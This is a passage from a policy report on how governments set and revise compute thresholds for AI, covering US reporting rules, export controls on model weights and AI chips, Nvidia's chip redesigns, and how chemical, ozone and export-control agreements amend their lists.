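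The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. A later president could therefore order similar reporting, with the same or different thresholds, without a new law.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

A week before Trump took office, BIS issued what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule added weights, as entry 4E091, to the list of goods and technology that may need an export licence. A control on chips alone would be easy to evade, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it.

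The entry covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to the rule's summary in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model is closed-weight if its developer does not publish the weights. Openly published weights were exempt, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that developers remained free to publish their models' weights.

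The control had a fixed limit and a moving one. It applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it left out those less advanced than the best openly published model. The second condition makes sense because a foreign buyer who can download an equally good model gains little from importing a closed one. If training compute decides which model is more advanced, the weights of a closed model need a licence when:

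training compute > the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the largest open model

In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B, a well-known open model, was below the fixed limit. If no other open model had passed that limit, it still applied. Suppose one company had a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and another had one trained with 5 × 10^26. Both would need a licence to export the weights, unless an exception applied. If a third developer then published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would rise to that figure at once, without BIS having to review anything or issue a new rule. The first company would no longer need a licence, but the second still would.

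This design would have dealt with only one of the two ways a fixed threshold goes out of date. The limit could rise as open models grew, but it could not fall below 10^26 as training became more efficient.

Compute would also be a poor basis for comparing open and closed models. Publishing a large but badly trained model would free better closed models from the control. An open model that matched the leading models with a tenth of their compute might not change the limit at all, although it would make controlling their weights just as pointless. Comparing test results would avoid both problems, but exporters and officials would have to agree on which tests to use.

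Exporters would also need to know the size of the largest open model, whose developer might be a foreign company that doesn't disclose its training compute. A Chinese company could loosen the American control by publishing a larger model. That would be consistent with the rule's purpose, since foreign buyers would already have access to the published model.

None of this was tested in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

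### From non-enforcement to repeal

The announcement of May 2025 is often described as a repeal, but the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues the rule |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it won't enforce the rule and plans to rescind it |
| 26 February 2026 | BIS sends the White House budget office a final rule meant to rescind parts of it |
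| 13 March 2026 | BIS withdraws that final rule |
| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule formally repeals most of the 2025 rule, including 4E091 |

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which reported the failed attempt that March, could not explain the withdrawal.

Commerce added to the confusion by issuing two versions of its May 2025 press release, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

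Companies had to decide how far to rely on a press release. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that some had been told they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, although Commerce had publicly disowned the rest of it. A company that exported controlled weights without a licence was still breaking a published regulation, and officials had discussed allowing more time to bring cases over some export violations. Prosecution under the disowned rule was therefore unlikely but possible.

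As of mid-2026, BIS planned to complete the repeal by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It finished about seven weeks late, in a rule mainly about remote access to AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both report that the rule removed the entry for model weights.

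### What executive speed achieved

Biden created the reporting thresholds by executive order, and Commerce was collecting information under it within three months. BIS put its control on model weights into effect the day it issued the rule, and invited comments only afterwards. The European Commission could not have acted as quickly under the AI Act, and California's legislators would have needed to pass a bill.

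But neither administration used this speed to keep a threshold current. Commerce spent ten months preparing its proposed reporting rule and kept the threshold at 10^26. Only the export rule's moving limit on weights would have updated without a further decision, and it ended with the rest of that rule. Trump removed the thresholds because he objected to the policies they served, not because of new evidence about compute or risk.

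Formally repealing the export rule took much longer than repealing the order, because BIS had to issue another regulation. For companies, though, Commerce's announcement that it wouldn't enforce the rule mattered more than the date of repeal. State legislation is harder to update than an executive order but also harder to undo, and California's law still uses the 10^26 threshold although the federal order has been revoked.

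By late 2026, none of the thresholds from section 4.2 or the control on weights remained in force. Training compute was probably still used in other federal rules. The Treasury's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies, which took effect in January 2025, use it to help decide which investments they cover. Those restrictions apply to investors, however, and there is no clear sign of a current federal rule that requires an American developer to report a model because of its training compute.

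In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but did not plan to publish the text, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, as the 2025 export control did. Outsiders can't tell whether it selects the remaining models by compute, by capability or case by case.

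## Export controls on computers and AI chips

The United States has limited exports of fast computers for more than 30 years, and officials have revised those limits far more often than any AI threshold. Presidents raised the main limit in seven steps between 1993 and 2002, to almost a thousand times its starting value. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the control on model weights, has also limited exports of AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, twice responded by designing products that fell outside the limits.

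### Limits on computer speed, 1992 to 2002

The Commerce Department measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company needed a licence to export a computer above the limit, so officials could refuse buyers who might use it to design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. From 1996, the limit depended on which of four tiers officials had assigned to the buyer's country. Most of the later debate was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

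The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. The figures from 1996 onwards are for tier 3.

| Date of decision | Speed above which an export needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
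| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every ten months on average. Some increase was unavoidable because new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004, and many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

The separate limits for military and civilian buyers relied on officials knowing who would use a computer. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence requirement, and the United States negotiated for two years before Russia agreed to move them. Officials dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in 2000.

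### The waiting period that Congress imposed

A November 1997 defence law slowed these increases. To raise the limit for tier 3, the president had to send Congress a report justifying the new figure, then wait six months before it took effect.

Computers were improving too quickly for a six-month wait to work well. On 26 July 1999, President Clinton reported that he would raise the threshold for notifying the Commerce Department of a computer sale from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The wait ended at the start of February 2000, and on the same day his administration announced a further increase to 12,500. That increase took effect on 14 August, and on 30 August he told Congress of more changes.

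Congress shortened the wait for new limits to 60 days in October 2000. Moving a country to a less restricted tier still required a 120-day wait, even when there was little to debate. In February 2006, President Bush reported a new limit and a plan to move Bulgaria, by then a NATO member, out of tier 3. The limit took effect in April and Bulgaria's move in June.

The waiting period gave Congress time to react, but the law does not seem to have provided for a vote at the end. Legislators who opposed an increase would have had to pass a new law to stop it.

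### What the auditors found

The president's report had to cover whether foreign companies sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A related law required GAO to review each change, and GAO criticized the justification for every increase from 1999 to 2006.

The best-documented case is the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a change the previous August. In his report, the president argued that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which ran at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and he named ten companies as their makers. GAO contacted all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was producing such a server by May. Some of the others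 had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for it.

The Commerce Department had not studied foreign supply itself. Its officials told the auditors that industry had made its case informally. The president's report also contained little analysis of military uses, and it discussed only countries that lacked experience with fast computers, so it left out China and Russia.

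GAO found in 2000 that officials had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. Officials kept raising the limit because they believed that computers at the old limit had become too common to control. But a computer that can help design a missile is just as useful for that purpose when more shops sell it. If such computers really are widely available, the limit is pointless to enforce, which is a good reason to raise it.

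The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism in 2002 but defended the increase. It argued that countries could reach high speeds without buying a controlled machine by linking many cheap computers into a cluster. In December 2000, GAO had criticised earlier reports for ignoring clusters that already exceeded the new limits. But a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single fast computer. If State was right, the limit was already ineffective. Defense's conclusion would mean that the limit still had some use, but that MTOPS was a poor way to set it because it did not distinguish clusters from single computers.

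### The new measure of 2006

BIS stopped using MTOPS on 24 April 2006, mainly because of what the formula counted, according to its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS included operations on numbers with few binary digits (bits). Cheap processors had become very good at these operations because they are useful for video and sound, and counting them could double a system's apparent ability to do scientific work. The formula also rated clusters of ordinary processors about as highly as vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for defence research.

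The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on long numbers, of 64 bits or more. It then applies a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

A computer's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. BIS set the limit at 0.75. A vector computer performing one trillion operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a licence. A cluster of non-vector processors with the same speed scores 0.3, which is below the limit, and would have to perform 2.5 trillion operations per second to reach it.

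BIS based the figure on tests by the Defense and Energy departments and on the clusters China had already built, some of which were among the world's 500 fastest computers. This was more evidence than the administration had offered in 2002, but GAO still found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the report to Congress fell short of the law's requirements.

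Replacing the measure had taken more than ten years. A Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Three things probably contributed to the delay: the 1997 law referred to the old measure by name, other governments that shared the control list had to agree to a new measure, and the main alternatives required data that manufacturers kept secret. Governments next agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the president did not report the change to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

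Officials also neglected some less prominent thresholds. One rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an extra review, but from 1998 the main controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered anything. BIS admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the exemption. A separate anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. BIS converted that threshold into the new unit without asking whether it still made sense.

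### The October 2022 chip test

BIS brought short operations back when it first controlled AI chips, on 7 October 2022, because AI training relies heavily on them. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

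The second condition was there because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its data rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same processing performance as the A100 but a data rate of 400. It met only the first condition, so it needed no licence. In 2023, Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling a version of the H100 called the H800. The slower connection made large training runs less efficient, but Chinese developers could partly make up for this by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data.

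### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023 by removing the data-rate condition. A chip could now need a licence because of its computing power alone, which BIS renamed total processing performance (TPP) and defined more exactly:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. The A800 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. This exceeds the limit of 4,800, and the chip's slower connection no longer kept it outside the controls.

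A limit on TPP alone would have invited another redesign. A company could divide one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the main control if its density was at least 5.92. For example, a small chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needed a licence even though its TPP is less than half the main limit. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

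Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall outside both bands:

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Data rate between chips, in gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Area, in square millimetres | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Licence needed under the October 2022 test? | Yes | No | No |
| Licence needed under the October 2023 test? | Yes | Yes | No |

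The H20's TPP was just over 1% below the lower band's limit. Nvidia had reduced the specifications that BIS measured while keeping or improving others. The H20 exchanges data with other chips faster than the A100, and it reads its own memory faster than the H100, a much more powerful chip. Memory speed matters because a chip repeatedly reads a model's parameters as it generates text. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good at running finished models, which became more important as developers began to let models work longer on each question.

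### The H20 licence requirement of 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Officials imposed the requirement by letter instead of publishing a new rule, and the public learned of it from Nvidia's notice to investors.

A letter is quick and gives other companies no published number to design around, but it also means they don't know where the limit is. There was little time to see whether the requirement worked, because in July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences after all. In August, President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

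### The terms for selling the H200

Trump loosened the controls much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. BIS put the policy into a rule 38 days later.

The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials treat licence applications but not which chips need a licence. Before, officials would normally refuse to license a chip this powerful for China. Now, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, they decide case by case. BIS probably chose both numbers to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

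The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must be no more than 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- Exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

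The number of chips allowed under the 50% cap rises with American sales, without any action by BIS. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 500,000 to China. Other parts of the rule make it harder to redesign chips to qualify. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not use the policy for a new chip with a TPP of 20,999. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

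BIS did not invite comments before issuing the rule. The rule took effect the day it was published, 15 January 2026, without a waiting period like the one Congress had imposed on computer limits.

### How many H200s reached China

For months, Nvidia exported very few H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Kessler was including exports to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

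In November, the committee released documents showing that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). The export data was confidential, and the committee used a legal power to publish it in the national interest. Congress could therefore examine the policy only after officials had applied it for months.

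China's own restrictions on H200 imports were a large part of the explanation. Its government wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters figures in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

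Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold or the Hong Kong figure is too high. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and did not explain why.

### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

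Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The October 2023 rule prohibited exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China but did not mention rented computing. Chip imports then rose sharply in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

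BIS addressed this in the rule of 19 November 2026 that also repealed the control on model weights. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

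The limit of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a data centre at the limit would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit should therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a very large model in one such data centre, though efficiency gains will let it do more each year with the same computing power.

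Redesigning chips doesn't get around a limit on a data centre's total computing power, because a centre with chips half as powerful is allowed twice as many. A company might get around it by renting just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, since BIS only adds up the computing power of "linked" ones, which share work over a network. Training a single large model this way would be hard, but running many copies of a finished one would be much easier.

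BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental. The National Law Review article is openly sceptical, and companies had good reason to read the rule differently, because BIS had never expressly stated this prohibition. Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million figure and on how BIS adds up linked data centres before comments close on 19 January 2027.

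BIS issued the 2026 rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Technical progress, redesign and changes of policy

Officials revised these limits for different reasons, and the time they took varied widely:

| Original rule or measure | Revision | Time between them | Main cause |
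|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS, judged a poor measure in November 1995 | New measure, April 2006 | 10 years and 5 months | Technical progress |
| Chip test of October 2022 | TPP and density, October 2023 | 12 months | Redesigned chips (A800 and H800) |
| Chip test of October 2023 | Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Just under 18 months | Redesigned chip (H20) |
| Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Promise to grant licences, July 2025 | 3 months | Change of policy |
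| Wording on foreign customers, October 2023 | Limit on rented computing, November 2026 | 37 months | Companies rented chips instead of buying them |

Technical progress gradually makes a limit too low for its purpose, and officials can see this coming. They raised the MTOPS limit often but took a decade to change the measure itself. Redesign makes a limit ineffective much faster, because a company can read the test on the day it comes out and start work on a chip that falls just outside the controls. The correction is therefore late almost from the start. BIS needed only a new rule or a letter each time, but it first had to decide that the redesigned chip was dangerous enough to control, while Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in arguing that it wasn't.

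The causes can be hard to tell apart because officials tend to cite technical progress whatever the reason. In 2002, after an industry group asked for an increase, the administration justified it by citing servers that hardly anyone was making. When BIS allowed H200 sales in 2026, Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS). Nvidia had released faster chips by then, which gives his argument some force if the aim is only to keep China a generation behind. But nine months earlier, the same administration had restricted the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, and it was now willing to license chips with a TPP of almost 21,000. Chips did not improve nearly that much in nine months, so most of the difference must be due to a change of policy.

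## How existing treaties change their annexes

International agreements on weapons, pollution and exports have relied on lists of controlled items for decades, and some have special procedures for updating those lists. A state joins a treaty by ratifying it, which often requires a vote in its parliament, and changes to the main text usually must also be ratified. This process is too slow to keep a list of chemicals current, so negotiators tend to put general obligations in the main text and technical details in annexes, which governments' representatives can change without going back to their parliaments.

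States that join a treaty with amendable lists accept that the lists may change in ways they dislike. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports differ mainly in how much power they give a state that opposes a change.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons and carries the strictest rules. States must declare the facilities that make these chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, inspects them.

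The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to amend. Under Article XV, a majority of all member states must vote for an amendment at a special conference, and a single vote against defeats it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

Changes to the schedules follow a lighter procedure for technical matters:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
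2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
3. Every member state then has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If even one state objects, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or Conference sets another period.

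Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on the OPCW, the Conference tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. One state can therefore delay a change to the schedules but can't veto it. No state has to ratify the change, and it also binds those that voted against it.

Without an objection, the procedure should take about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days). The first time states used it to add chemicals, it took 600 days.

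### How Novichok nerve agents reached the list

Soviet chemists began developing the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The governments feared that naming the agents would expose their intelligence sources and help other countries make them. Because the omission was deliberate, a faster procedure would not have prevented it.

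On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. That June, two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

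Governments were discussing changes to the schedules within weeks of the poisoning. Guatemala raised the possibility on 4 April 2018, and Russia itself asked the Director-General to draft a change two weeks later. But only a member state can start the procedure, and according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), those calling for a change had not fully appreciated this. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted the first formal proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the poisoning. The deadlines in Article XV apply only once a proposal has been made.

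The three countries proposed two broad families of molecules. Each family has a fixed core with four places where a chemist can attach different groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle gives a calculation of how many molecules this allows. If ring-shaped groups are left out, there are 879 possible carbon chains. Two of the places can hold any of these chains or a hydrogen atom, so they have 880 options each. The other two places are interchangeable, which gives 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. One family therefore contains:

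880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11 molecules

Russia submitted a rival proposal on 29 November 2018. It listed only seven molecules from these two families but added three other groups:

- a single Novichok of a different type;
- two families of carbamates, which are chemically unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War;
- 14 compounds that some publications had described as Novichoks.

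Russia complained that the broad families of chemicals could include substances of fairly low toxicity. Listing families does have that drawback, but a chemist can evade a list of single molecules by slightly changing one of them, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall outside American export limits.

The Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February, the Council rejected the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that the 14 compounds did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, a few days before the joint proposal would have become final, Russia objected to it, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package.

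Both proposals then had to wait for the Conference in November. Russia tried to merge them, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia submitted a modified version of its proposal without the 14 compounds. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that this version took account of the Director-General's evaluation. On 27 November, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, which took a few seconds according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

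The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. If Russia had not objected, the joint proposal would have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around mid-October, about eight months earlier. The delay had some benefit, because the final list also included the carbamates and the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal.

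Delay could still help a state conceal a facility, because states did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia finished the demolition by June 2020, it would never have to declare the centre under the new rules.

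### The general ban on toxic chemicals as weapons

Using a Novichok in Salisbury violated the Convention even though the agent wasn't on any schedule. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This is known as the general-purpose criterion. The schedules have the narrower function of identifying chemicals that need routine declarations and inspections. The annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

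An outdated schedule weakened inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not affect its ban on chemical weapons. Until June 2020, a laboratory studying Novichoks for a permitted purpose did not have to report its work under the Schedule 1 rules, but making them as weapons already violated the Convention.

The general ban was soon needed again. In August 2020, less than three months after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted Novichok. The OPCW reported that its structure combined features of two of the new entries. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that Russia should have proposed a whole family instead of a single extra Novichok, and that neither proposal covered a closely related family. Their description of the missing family seems to match the Navalny agent. The gap was known before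 the revised list took effect, but filling it would have required another proposal and probably another year.

Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and wants member states to reaffirm the general ban. But the ban is harder to apply than a list, because officials must judge what someone intends to do with a chemical. It is also hard to enforce against a government. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to answer four questions about the Navalny poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. The states could have requested a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest means of checking compliance, but had not done so when Kelle wrote.

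### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the limits on a substance already in the annexes through an "adjustment", which binds all of them. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, members base adjustments on regular scientific and technical assessments. The Protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment passes with all three of the following:

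- two-thirds of the members present and voting;
- a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply, among those present and voting;
- a majority of the other members present and voting.

Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of members' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave a few large consumers a lot of power. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other members. Either group can now block an adjustment, but no single country can. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members are formally notified of it.

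The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from December 1995, changed a single number in the limit on HCFCs, chemicals that had replaced the more damaging CFCs in uses such as refrigeration. An industrialised country's yearly limit was its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus a percentage of its CFC consumption that year, and the members cut the percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For a country that consumed 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, the limit fell from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800.

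The Copenhagen meeting of November 1992 shows the difference between the two procedures clearly, because members used both. The adjustments became binding on all members on 22 September 1993. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that this happened automatically under Article 2. The amendment, which added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide to the controlled substances, came into force in June 1994, and only for countries that had ratified it.

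A particular country can take much longer to ratify an amendment. In October 2016, members agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. That amendment came into force at the start of 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

A state that votes against an adjustment and loses has to comply or leave the Protocol, but it can stay outside an amendment by not ratifying it. In both cases the other members can go ahead. The possibility of a vote probably makes consensus easier to reach, because a lone opponent gains little by refusing to compromise.

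### The Wassenaar Arrangement after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political agreement from 1996, not a treaty. Its 42 members include the United States, most European countries, Japan and Russia, but not China. They keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Each member puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license an export. The American limits on computer speed were partly based on these lists.

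Technical experts from the member states negotiate changes during the year, and the members adopt them by consensus at a meeting each December. There is no vote if consensus fails, so any member can block any change.

This became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Members still agreed on some minor changes, but not on controls that many of them wanted for newer technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. Western governments have generally blamed Russia, but the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't check who blocked each proposal.

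Several members then introduced the missing controls on their own. Spain did so in 2023, followed by others including Britain, France, Canada and Japan. The United States added quantum computers and several chip technologies to its list in September 2024, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The European Union added similar items to its common list in 2025.

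Members could adopt national controls because the Arrangement had never prevented them from controlling more than the shared list. These controls have allowed willing states to stay up to date despite Russia's veto. But they began on different dates and their wording can differ, so exporters have to check several lists instead of one. A buyer can also look for a supplier in a country that hasn't adopted the controls.

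| Type of change | What it requires | What one unwilling state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, main text | A majority of all members with no vote against, then ratification by those in favour | Defeat it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | A Council recommendation with no objection, or a decision of the Conference | Delay it until the next Conference |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with separate majorities in both groups | Vote against it, but comply if outvoted |
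| Montreal Protocol, amendment | Adoption by the members, then ratification | Stay outside it |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, common lists | Consensus | Block it, though others can act nationally |

### How well these models fit AI

Writers on AI governance have drawn on all three agreements. Some suggest a general treaty followed by more specific protocols, like those for the ozone layer, or an international inspectorate like the OPCW. Others suggest coordinating export controls among willing states.

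The Montreal Protocol's procedure seems the best fit for a compute threshold. Changing 10^25 FLOP to another value is much like changing the percentage in the protocol's HCFC limit from 3.1 to 2.8, and a qualified majority could do it based on a regular assessment. Adding a new measure, such as the computation a model uses after training, would be more like adding a substance, and governments might reasonably insist on ratifying it. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction when it lets the Commission add high-risk uses but not new areas.

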